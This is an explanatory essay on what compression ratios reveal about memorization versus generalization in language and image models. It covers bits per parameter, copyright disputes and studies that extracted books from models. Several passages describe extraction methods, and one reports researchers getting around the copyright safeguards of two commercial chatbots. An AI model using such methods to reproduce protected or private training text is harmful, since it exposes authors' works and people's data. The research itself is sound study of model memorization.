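# What Compression Ratios Show About Memorization and Generalization in AI Models

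## The argument from compression, and the terms it uses

People who make the argument from compression infer what an AI model has learned from how small the model is. Developers build a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, by running a program over an enormous collection of text or pictures. The resulting file is far smaller than the collection. Many people conclude that the file cannot contain the collection, so it must contain something more general, which will let the model handle situations that were not in the collection. Computer scientists, executives, lawyers and essayists have used parts of this reasoning, sometimes to reach opposite conclusions.

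Laid out in full, it has four steps:

1. Size: the model's file is much smaller than its training data.
2. Storage: so the file cannot hold the data.
3. Structure: so the model must hold what many examples share, such as rules, regularities and concepts.
4. Transfer: so the model will handle new cases as its makers intend.

Anyone can check the size step by looking up two numbers. Each later step introduced by "so" is a separate claim that could be wrong even if the others are right.

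### What a model is and how it produces output

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Large models have billions of them. For each training example, a program runs the model, computes a score for how badly it did (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Developers usually keep some data out of training. If no copies of this held-out data slipped into the training set, a model can't achieve a low loss on it just by storing the training examples, as it could on the training data.

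A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator in the disputes below, generates pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the model many times. Each pass removes some of the noise, and a text caption steers the result. Neither kind of model reads its training set when it runs, so any training example it outputs came from the weights and whatever the user typed.

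### Who argues this way, and who resists

The most quoted compression ratio in the debate is 50,000 to one, from the claim that Stable Diffusion turned 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for a group of artists, attributes the claim to Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, speaking on the Narratives Podcast in September 2022. Mostaque repeated it that December on the TWIML AI Podcast, where he put the training set at 2 billion images, which works out to about one byte of the file per image.

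Retellings tend to omit the end of the original remark, where Mostaque said the file "can recreate any of those" images. He was boasting about how much the model had kept. Five months later, in No Priors' *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI?* (2023), he argued that compressing terabytes into a few gigabytes must lose the "factualness" of the data, while "the principle-based analysis" survives. This argument combines the storage step and the structure step. It is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark, since a file that can recreate any of its training images has not lost them.

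The artists based their case on the earlier version. Stability replied that an "isolated" statement from its chief executive could not show an intent to foster infringement. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the copyright claims go forward. It held that the model might contain the works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", and that this did not bar the claims at that stage. The court left the question of whether the model does contain them for later.

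Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* states the argument from size to generalization most clearly. Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, preserves the original exactly, while lossy compression, as in a JPEG or an MP3, permanently discards some of it. A language model is trained on tens of terabytes of data but takes up only gigabytes, so on Conklin's account it cannot keep everything verbatim and "has to forget". A lossy format "is forced to abstract": it drops idiosyncratic detail and puts things that play similar roles close together, which is why the model can answer prompts it wasn't trained on. The essay also gives a good reason to worry about the transfer step. An MP3 encoder suits the sounds people listen to, so it will probably discard the only information in a recording of a dog whistle.

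AI companies have used the storage step of the argument for legal purposes. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), and Google made a similar statement.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches the structure step without relying on file size. In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he revisited an idea from 2016, which The Decoder sums up as the claim that good compressors can become good predictors. As Kim explains the theory, an ideal compressor given a large unlabelled dataset X, such as web text, and a smaller dataset Y for a particular task looks for the shortest program that prints both. If X and Y have structure in common, the program can encode that structure once and use it for both, so compressing X helps with Y. This argument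 is much better than the one from file size, but no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so real training is at best an approximation. The benefit also exists only where X and Y share structure, which no compressor can guarantee.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang objected to this argument early. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), he asks the reader to imagine losing the internet and having a private server with one per cent of the space needed to save it. A lossy program could compress the text a hundred to one by storing statistical regularities in place of words, but exact quotations could not be recovered. Chiang grants the storage step. He doubts the structure step, though he explains the case for it better than most of its supporters do. The best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums is probably to derive the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator,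 which would then solve every other sum too. But GPT-3, the 2020 model on which OpenAI built ChatGPT, got only about ten per cent of five-digit additions and subtractions right and seemed not to carry the 1. Chiang concluded that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and that paraphrase merely looks like understanding to people used to grading students.

Part of this argument is out of date. GPT-3's mistakes in arithmetic are no guide to how current models perform. Models can also reproduce exact quotations, and The Atlantic reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale extracted the near-complete text of several novels from Anthropic's Claude. The argument is still logically correct that a program can shrink a file of sums a good deal without implementing the rules of arithmetic.

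Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepts Chiang's comparison but draws a different lesson from it. JPEG compression and language modeling both replace an original distribution of images or texts with a simpler one that does not quite match. It is a defect when a JPEG shows something that was not in the photograph, but when a language model gives high probability to a sentence absent from its training set, the result may be a hallucination or the generalization its makers wanted. Lossiness alone does not determine which it is, and Cho thinks the real question is which ingredients of training produce the desirable kind of mismatch.

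The storage step has a simpler problem. A large enough compression ratio shows that the file cannot hold all of the training data, but not that it holds none of the data or lacks a particular book. dkg's *AI as a Compression Problem* considers a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 200 gigabytes. *Moby Dick* compresses losslessly to under 0.4 megabytes, so a 200-gigabyte file has room for half a million such books. dkg rightly calls this "fuzzy math", because weights do not store data the way a disk does and only measurement can tell how much they hold about the training data. The calculation still illustrates how a file too small for all of the data can have room for many whole books.

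Matthew Sag, a legal scholar, criticizes the metaphor from the opposite side. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, counsel relayed an expert's view that training resembles zipping a file, and that the model therefore just repeats its data. Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* calls the term "technically accurate" and "thoroughly misleading". An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, whereas language models memorize unevenly. They are likelier to memorize works that appear many times in the training data, but beyond such generalities nobody can predict which works a model will retain. One memorized book therefore doesn't prove that the model contains the rest. Sag directs this argument at plaintiffs, but it weakens the storage step just as much, because a ratio is an average over the whole collection and the dispute is nearly always about particular items. Carlini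 (2025), who led some of the first papers to extract training examples from models, complains that lawyers cite those papers as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they do not.

### Bits, code length and training loss

Most of these writers use "compression" to mean that something big became small. Information theory defines the term more strictly, and that definition is directly related to how language models are trained.

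One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits can tell four possibilities apart, so a sender can transmit any message in the symbols A, B, C and D at two bits per symbol. If some symbols are commoner than others, the sender can do better:

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
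| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average is now ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per symbol.

No codeword may begin with another codeword, or the receiver could not tell where one ends. Giving A the codeword 0 therefore uses up every string that starts with 0, which is half of them. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a fraction 2^−L of all strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. The average length is smallest when each symbol's fraction equals its probability p, so that 2^−L = p. Solving for L gives L = −log₂ p, so halving a symbol's probability adds one bit to its codeword.

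Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of one half. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard solution, arithmetic coding, with the string AIXI. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible symbol, with widths proportional to the symbols' probabilities, and keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred. For the first letter, A, it keeps 0 to 0.45. It then divides that piece in the same way and keeps 0.09 to 0.36 for the letter I. After the last symbol, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability of the entire string, and the encoder sends a binary fraction that identifies the interval. With exact arithmetic, the code is less than two bits longer than −log₂ of that probability, however long the string is.

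A code is short only for the source it fits. Suppose A and D in the table swap frequencies while the sender keeps the old codewords. The average rises to 2.5 bits, more than the two bits that a sender who knew nothing about the source would use.

For a text of n tokens, the probability that a language model gives the whole is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

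code length = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The usual training loss of a language model is this same sum, averaged per token and normally taken with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. Lowering the training loss and shortening the code for the training text are therefore one operation. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 saves about 0.14 bits per token, which over a trillion tokens comes to some 18 gigabytes. (The identity does not carry over directly to diffusion models, which usually train on the error in their estimate of the noise.)

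A short code for the training text does not by itself show that a model has learned structure, although Delétang and colleagues write that "a model that compresses well generalizes well". The sum that gives the code length has no term for how the model came by its probabilities. A model that has memorized a poem gives each next word a probability near 1, so it encodes the poem in almost no bits if the weights are not counted. The receiver also needs the weights, and two-part and prequential codes are two ways to account for them.

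### Three quantities under one name

People use "compression ratio" for at least three things. One is the data-to-weights ratio, which is the size of the training data divided by the size of the trained model's weights. Stable Diffusion's 50,000 to one and Chiang's hundred to one are both ratios of this kind. Calculating this ratio involves no decoding, so it alone doesn't show whether anyone can get the data back.

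The compression rate is compressed size divided by original size, for data that can be recovered exactly, and lower is better. Delétang and colleagues report that the ordinary program gzip compresses a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia to 32.3 per cent of its original size, and that Chinchilla, a language model trained primarily on text, compresses patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent. This quantity is very different from the data-to-weights ratio, since the Chinchilla figure measures how well a model predicts data quite unlike most of what it trained on. That figure is also a raw rate, which leaves out the size of the model; an adjusted rate includes it. The third quantity, the adversarial compression ratio, is used in tests for memorized passages of text.

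### Memorization, generalization and abstraction

Memorization here means retaining information about particular training examples beyond what knowing their source would give. A model that completes a private person's phone number has shown this kind of memory, but completing "the capital of France is" doesn't show memory of any one page. Lawyers often want a narrower definition. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes one by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They distinguish this from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to generate the copy. A failed extraction therefore doesn't rule out memorization, since it may only mean that nobody found the right prompt.

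Generalization means predicting well on new data from the same source as the training data. The transfer step depends on out-of-distribution generalization, which means predicting well or behaving as intended on data that differ systematically from the training data. An abstraction is a rule or concept that a model applies across many examples instead of storing each one.

A model can memorize, generalize, and form abstractions at the same time. A model trained on Chiang's file of sums with one private letter mixed in might work out addition, solve sums that were not in the file, and recite the letter. Abstractions can also reduce how much the model must store to recite the letter, because a model that has learned English spelling and grammar needs to store only what is peculiar to that letter. Generalization does not prove abstraction. A program that stores every training example and answers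 each new question by copying the answer to the most similar old one has memorized everything, but it can still do quite well on held-out data.

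## Comparing the size of the data with what the weights can hold

A data-to-weights ratio becomes more useful when someone turns it into a budget. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of bits that each can hold about the training data gives the model's capacity. Dividing the capacity by the number of items in the training set gives the room per item:

room per item = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ number of items

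If a typical item needs more bits than this, the model cannot have stored them all.

The number of weights is easy to look up, but the number of bits each weight can store is harder to establish. dkg's figure of half a million copies of *Moby Dick* is based on the assumption that all 16 bits of every weight are free for storage. Training moves billions of weights together in small steps, and many different settings give nearly the same predictions, so a good part of those bits holds no information about the data. Since 2024, several groups have measured how many bits per weight can store data.

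### Which bits count as memorized

A model may give a training text a short code simply because it knows English well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by bringing in a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of where the text came from. They ask how many bits the trained model saves beyond what the reference model already saves:

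memorized bits in text x = max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a paragraph and the trained model needs 30. The trained model then holds 170 bits about that paragraph which general knowledge does not explain. If both models encode a proverb in 20 bits, the count is zero, even though the trained model can recite it. Morris and colleagues call the first quantity unintended memorization. They call the information a model holds about the process that generated the data generalization. (Their underlying definition uses the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute, so the code lengths of actual models stand in for them.)

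On real text, the number of bits counted as memorized depends on the reference model. A stronger reference model gives shorter codes, which leaves fewer bits to count as memorized. Other ways of separating memorization from generalization also have difficulties.

### Filling a model with random strings

Random strings avoid the difficulty because they contain no general patterns to learn. If a program draws each of a string's 64 tokens independently and uniformly from a list of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits and the whole string carries 704. Other tokens and other strings don't help predict a token, so the ideal reference model is known exactly. Any bits that a trained model saves when encoding a string must therefore be information about that particular string.

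Morris and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, on larger and larger sets of such strings. With few strings, the models memorized nearly everything. As the sets grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters would therefore reach its limit at around 5,100 strings.

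Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised their storage capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The figure is a lower bound, since better training might store more. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the procedure in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and found that the measured value rose with longer training. A model with 2.2 million parameters held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, each doubling of the training added only a few per cent. As a check, they scored strings that the model had never seen and found less than a quarter of a bit "memorized" in each.

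They also tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. These held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending partly on the adapter's position in the network. So capacity is not always 3.6 bits per parameter, even for one kind of network and one kind of data.

### Facts instead of strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier used a different method to arrive at about 2 bits per parameter. They invented people, chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and wrote short biographies in varied sentences. They counted only the information in the facts, not the wording. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits, and a university chosen from 300 carries about 8. The city where a person works adds nothing, because the employer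 determines it. Excluding the name, the facts in a biography total about 48 bits.

Models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token, as a web address might mark a Wikipedia page, reduced the drop to a factor of 2.

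The most careful measurement of 2026 at first seems to overturn these findings. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) criticize the earlier studies for tuning their training settings too little and stopping too soon. They searched for the smallest model that could recall every one of a set of random facts, presenting each fact up to 40,000 times. They report that capacity grows exponentially with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token.

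But that finding leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. In the largest experiment, with 49,920 facts, the table held 99 per cent of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, their six largest experiments give between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. This is the relevant figure for a budget because the table is part of the file.

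It is lower than 3.6 probably in part because they demanded perfect recall. A model can hold the most information in total while holding many items incompletely. In Tan and colleagues' tests, an adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, held 1.9 bits per parameter when it retained 93 per cent of its strings. When they gave it twice as many strings, it retained only 54 per cent of them but held 2.2 bits per parameter.

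Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got a much lower number, 0.785, from small transformers that had to learn one random label per example. Their task and training differ enough from the others that I don't think the gap means the results conflict about transformers in general.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies, shown 1,000 times | about 2 |
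| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, shown 100 times | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, LoRA adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Extra computation does not seem to increase how much a model can store. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), the *Ouro* project built models that run the same layers several times and found that they store roughly 2 bits per parameter with or without the repetition. Some researchers now trust these figures enough to estimate a model's size from the facts it stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this for closed models, using a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

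### A budget for a language model

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per training token.

A token of English is about four characters long. Strong language models can encode ordinary English in about one bit per character, so each token needs about 4 bits and the whole training set about 60 trillion. That is around 2,000 times what the weights can hold. A higher estimate of capacity would not close the gap, because even if all 16 bits of every weight stored text perfectly, the model could hold less than a four-hundredth of the training set.

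The same 28.8 billion bits could hold 48,000 long novels, assuming 600,000 characters per novel and one bit per character. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, the model could still hold about 27,000. The few books that researchers have recovered from commercial models would take up a very small fraction of either capacity.

Both totals are upper limits. Storing text at one bit per character requires a model that already knows English, and that knowledge has to fit in the same weights. The models in the capacity experiments were also trained on each item hundreds or thousands of times and had little else to learn, whereas most web pages appear in training only a few times, among a lot of junk. An upper limit is still the right number for testing the claim that a model "cannot" have stored something. This one rules out storing everything, but not storing a great deal.

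### When the data outgrow the weights

Morris and colleagues moved from random strings to real text to test whether the weights hold something more general when they cannot hold the data. They took short passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, removed duplicates, and used a large model trained on the whole collection as the reference.

With small datasets, memorization rose as the dataset grew, much as it had with random strings. Once the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, memorization began to fall. Loss on held-out text fell, rose to a peak and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The second fall began at about the point where the data exceeded the capacity measured on random strings. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one does better by storing what they have in common.

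This is the best experimental support I know of for concluding that a model has learned structure when its weights cannot hold the data. According to the 2025 abstract, models memorize until they are full, "at which point 'grokking' begins". But "grokking" usually means a sudden late improvement on held-out data during a single training run, and the abstract of the 2026 ICML version, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word.

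Models don't always memorize until they are full, either. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a fixed prime. A model with enough capacity could memorize the answers instead of learning the rule behind them, but small models with more than enough capacity to do so learned the rule immediately.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing how fast a model memorizes the data with how fast it learns the rule. By their fitted formula, memorizing random labels takes about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 passes when they fill half. The data fill more of a small model's capacity, so even when they fit, the model memorizes them slowly and learns the rule first. Larger models memorize faster, and many of them memorized the data before learning the rule.

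A shortage of room also doesn't guarantee that training will find the structure in the data. Basareh and colleagues built some datasets with regularities in them. In one, every relation worked both ways, as with siblings, so half of the facts followed from the other half. After a thorough search over training settings, models exploited this and needed fewer parameters than they did for random facts. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the regular facts took as large a model as the random ones. Under ordinary tuning, then, models that were short of room missed an abstraction that was available, whereas Conklin wrote that a lossy format "is forced to abstract".

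Morris and colleagues also worked out what a full model reveals about its training set. In a membership inference test, someone tries to tell training texts from fresh ones by checking whether the model's loss on them is unusually low. They fitted a law that predicts the success of this test from the ratio of capacity to dataset size, and then tried it on larger models. For one with 1.56 billion parameters, the results were as follows (the F1 score runs from about 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting):

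| Passages in training set | Capacity per passage, at 3.6 bits per parameter | Predicted F1 score | Measured F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | about 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 77 million | about 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 171 million | about 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has about 0.12 bits of capacity for each 64-token passage. At that level the test should do no better than chance on an average passage, though it may still succeed on an unusual one.

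### A budget for an image model

The same calculation for Stable Diffusion requires a count of the training images. Mostaque's figure of 2 billion is the size of LAION-2B, the collection of captioned web pictures that supplied most of them. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 700 million of the pictures in that collection are duplicates, which leaves around 1.3 billion distinct images.

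The developers also did not simply run through the whole collection. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives the number of training steps and the 2,048 images used in each. The first stage, the only one on the full English collection, took 237,000 steps. That is 485 million images, or less than a quarter of the collection. The next stage used 170 million high-resolution pictures, some perhaps from outside LAION-2B, and later stages used filtered subsets. Up to version 1.4, the model saw about 2.4 billion images, counting repeats. The number of distinct images must therefore be between 300 million, if the later stages added almost nothing new, and 1.5 billion, if they covered everything.

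A two-gigabyte file with 16 bits per weight contains about a billion weights. If each weight can store 3.6 bits, together they can store 3.6 billion bits, or between 2.4 and 12 bits per distinct image. The 3.6-bit figure comes from language models, so applying it here is a guess.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, in which a separate network has reduced 512 by 512 pixels to 16,384 numbers. If one bit per number were enough for a recognizable copy, each picture would take 16,384 bits, over a thousand times the room available for it. The weights again could not hold the whole training set, but they could hold about 220,000 such copies.

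Experiments on diffusion models also show that memorization capacity is limited and grows with model size. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that models with more parameters can memorize larger training sets before they start to generalize. Training time may limit memorization more than capacity does. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that in most practical setups the dataset is so large that training stops long before memorization would begin. If so, 220,000 is far too high for pictures that the model saw once or twice.

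### Where the budget misleads

The most common mistake is to treat the size of the file as the capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li converted trained models from 16-bit weights to 8-bit ones and found no loss of stored facts, even though the conversion halves the file and so doubles the data-to-weights ratio. At 4 bits the capacity did drop, to 0.7 bits per parameter. The ratio of 50,000 to one quoted for Stable Diffusion would be 25,000 to one if the same model were saved in 32-bit format.

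Averages cause more trouble in practice because they hide the unevenness that Sag described. A model with a budget of 0.12 bits per passage could hold a trace of every passage, or it could hold one passage in 2,000 completely and nothing of the rest. Morris and colleagues found that their models most strongly memorized passages with rare words, many of them in languages other than English. After training on about 260,000 passages, one model could reproduce a sequence of Japanese from its first token alone. Diffusion models seem to have the opposite bias, since *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that they memorize typical images first. I don't know of a theory that predicts both biases.

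Duplicates distort this comparison by inflating the number of items, since a model needs to store a repeated picture only once. They also give the repeated picture far more training. Webster and colleagues found a picture with more than 5,000 copies in LAION-2B. The first stage of Stable Diffusion's training covered about a quarter of the collection, so the model was probably trained on that picture about 1,200 times. That is more than the 1,000 presentations at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached capacity.

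Far fewer repeats can be enough. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in a dataset and trained an adapter on it for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the dataset, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times.

The share of duplicates also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) classes 54 per cent of LAION-2B's English entries as duplicates by comparing captions instead of images, but two pictures with the same caption may look nothing alike.

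Finally, the calculations for novels give the number of bits needed for an exact copy, but few concerns about memorization depend on exact copying. A court may find that a picture with slightly wrong colours is still a copy, and a model that reveals someone's medical history in different words still violates their privacy. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies is more than 300 characters long, so at one bit per character an exact copy would take over 300 bits. The facts in it, which are what the person described would want kept private, take about 48 bits.

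## Looking for stored text in language models

A capacity budget shows that a large language model has room for thousands of books, but not which texts it holds. The most direct way to find out is to try to extract a text from the model.

### How researchers measure extraction

In the usual test, a researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data and gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 English words). The model then generates 50 more, using the most likely token at each step. If these exactly match the rest of the passage, the passage counts as extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes these lengths as common in the field.

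A yes-or-no test discards a lot of information. A model fails if a single correct token was its second choice, even if it gave that token a high probability. Programs also often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many continuations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying together the probabilities of its 50 tokens. Researchers can get these probabilities by running the original passage through the model once, without repeated sampling. A model that gives every correct token 90 per cent still has only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting all 50 right. The paper counts a passage as extracted if the probability of the whole continuation is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average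 of about 87 per cent per token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a model from Meta's Llama 1 series reached 35 per cent, so a user could expect to see the exact words about once in every three tries.

These probabilities can be converted to code lengths. A probability of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 10 bits, whereas 50 tokens of ordinary English take about 200 bits at 4 bits per token. A passage that passes the test therefore takes about a twentieth as many bits as ordinary English of the same length, or fewer.

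### The early findings

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first paper on extracting training data from large language models in 2021. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that their first attempts produced many false positives. The model gave high probability to text it did not need to have memorized, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 and repetitions of "I love you". Carlini's group then scored each text a second time, with a smaller model or an ordinary compression program, and kept only the texts to which the main model gave unexpectedly high probability given the second score. Researchers who count memorized bits use reference models for a similar purpose.

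In a later paper, Carlini and colleagues ran the prefix test on models of different sizes. Larger models reproduced more of their training data, and so did models that received longer prompts. Text that occurred many times in the training data was also easier to extract. A longer prompt doesn't change the weights, so its effect shows that a short prompt can fail to extract text that the model has stored.

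These were averages over large samples of text. Extraction rates for random passages are usually low, and AI companies have cited them in court to argue that memorization is a rare "bug".

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested whether 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had memorized individual books. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. Because half the sample was hand-picked, it is weak evidence of what share of all books a model has memorized.

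For each book, they started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

About 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages passed the test on Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2 per cent, but the model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3 per cent. The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, at three stricter thresholds. All three models had trained on Books3.

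| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

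The two Llama models are a good test of reasoning from compression ratios because they are nearly the same size. Meta trained the older one on 1.4 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion, so the newer model's data-to-weights ratio is about ten times as high. At the 50 per cent threshold, the newer model holds almost ten times as much of *Harry Potter*, even though the ratio alone would lead one to expect it to hold less of any given book.

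Model size does not reliably predict coverage of a single book either. Pythia 12B, the smallest model in the table, has the highest coverage of *Sandman Slim* at 50 per cent, though all the figures for that book are tiny. Models of similar size from different companies also differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Training data may explain part of that gap, since the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they used Books3.

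The coverage test supplies fresh original text for every passage, so high coverage alone does not show that anyone can recover a book in one piece. To test this, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of *Harry Potter*, then used the model's own output as the prompt for each next stretch. Their only other help was to supply chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. The model produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

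### Books in commercial models

The prefix test works poorly on commercial chatbots. Developers train them to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it, and also add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Outsiders usually cannot see the token probabilities either.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recovered long stretches of books from four commercial models from 2025. This is the Stanford and Yale work that The Atlantic reported on. For each of thirteen books, the researchers gave the model a short piece of the opening and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 the researchers first had to get around the safeguards. To exclude chance resemblances, they counted only nearly word-for-word stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the same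 order as in the book.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they had memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced was still about 3,700 words.

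GPT-4.1 produced no text that counted as a match with *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote original scenes with the book's characters and events, such as a young lord fighting pale creatures armed with swords of ice. The model had evidently retained a good deal about the story, but a test for matching words doesn't measure that.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that does not depend on the text's own opening. A program searches for the shortest prompt of any kind, including gibberish, that makes the model produce a given string exactly. The adversarial compression ratio compares the two lengths:

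adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the string ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

The sentence "To be or not to be, that is the question." is 12 tokens long. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a 4-token prompt that makes a model produce it, so the compression ratio is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. They count a string as memorized if its ratio is above 1, reasoning that whatever the prompt did not supply must have come from the model's weights.

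The ratio can reveal text that a model no longer reproduces when prompted. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it further to forget 5 per cent of them. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the targeted answers exactly, so it would have passed an ordinary completion test for forgetting. But a considerable share of those answers still had ratios above 1.

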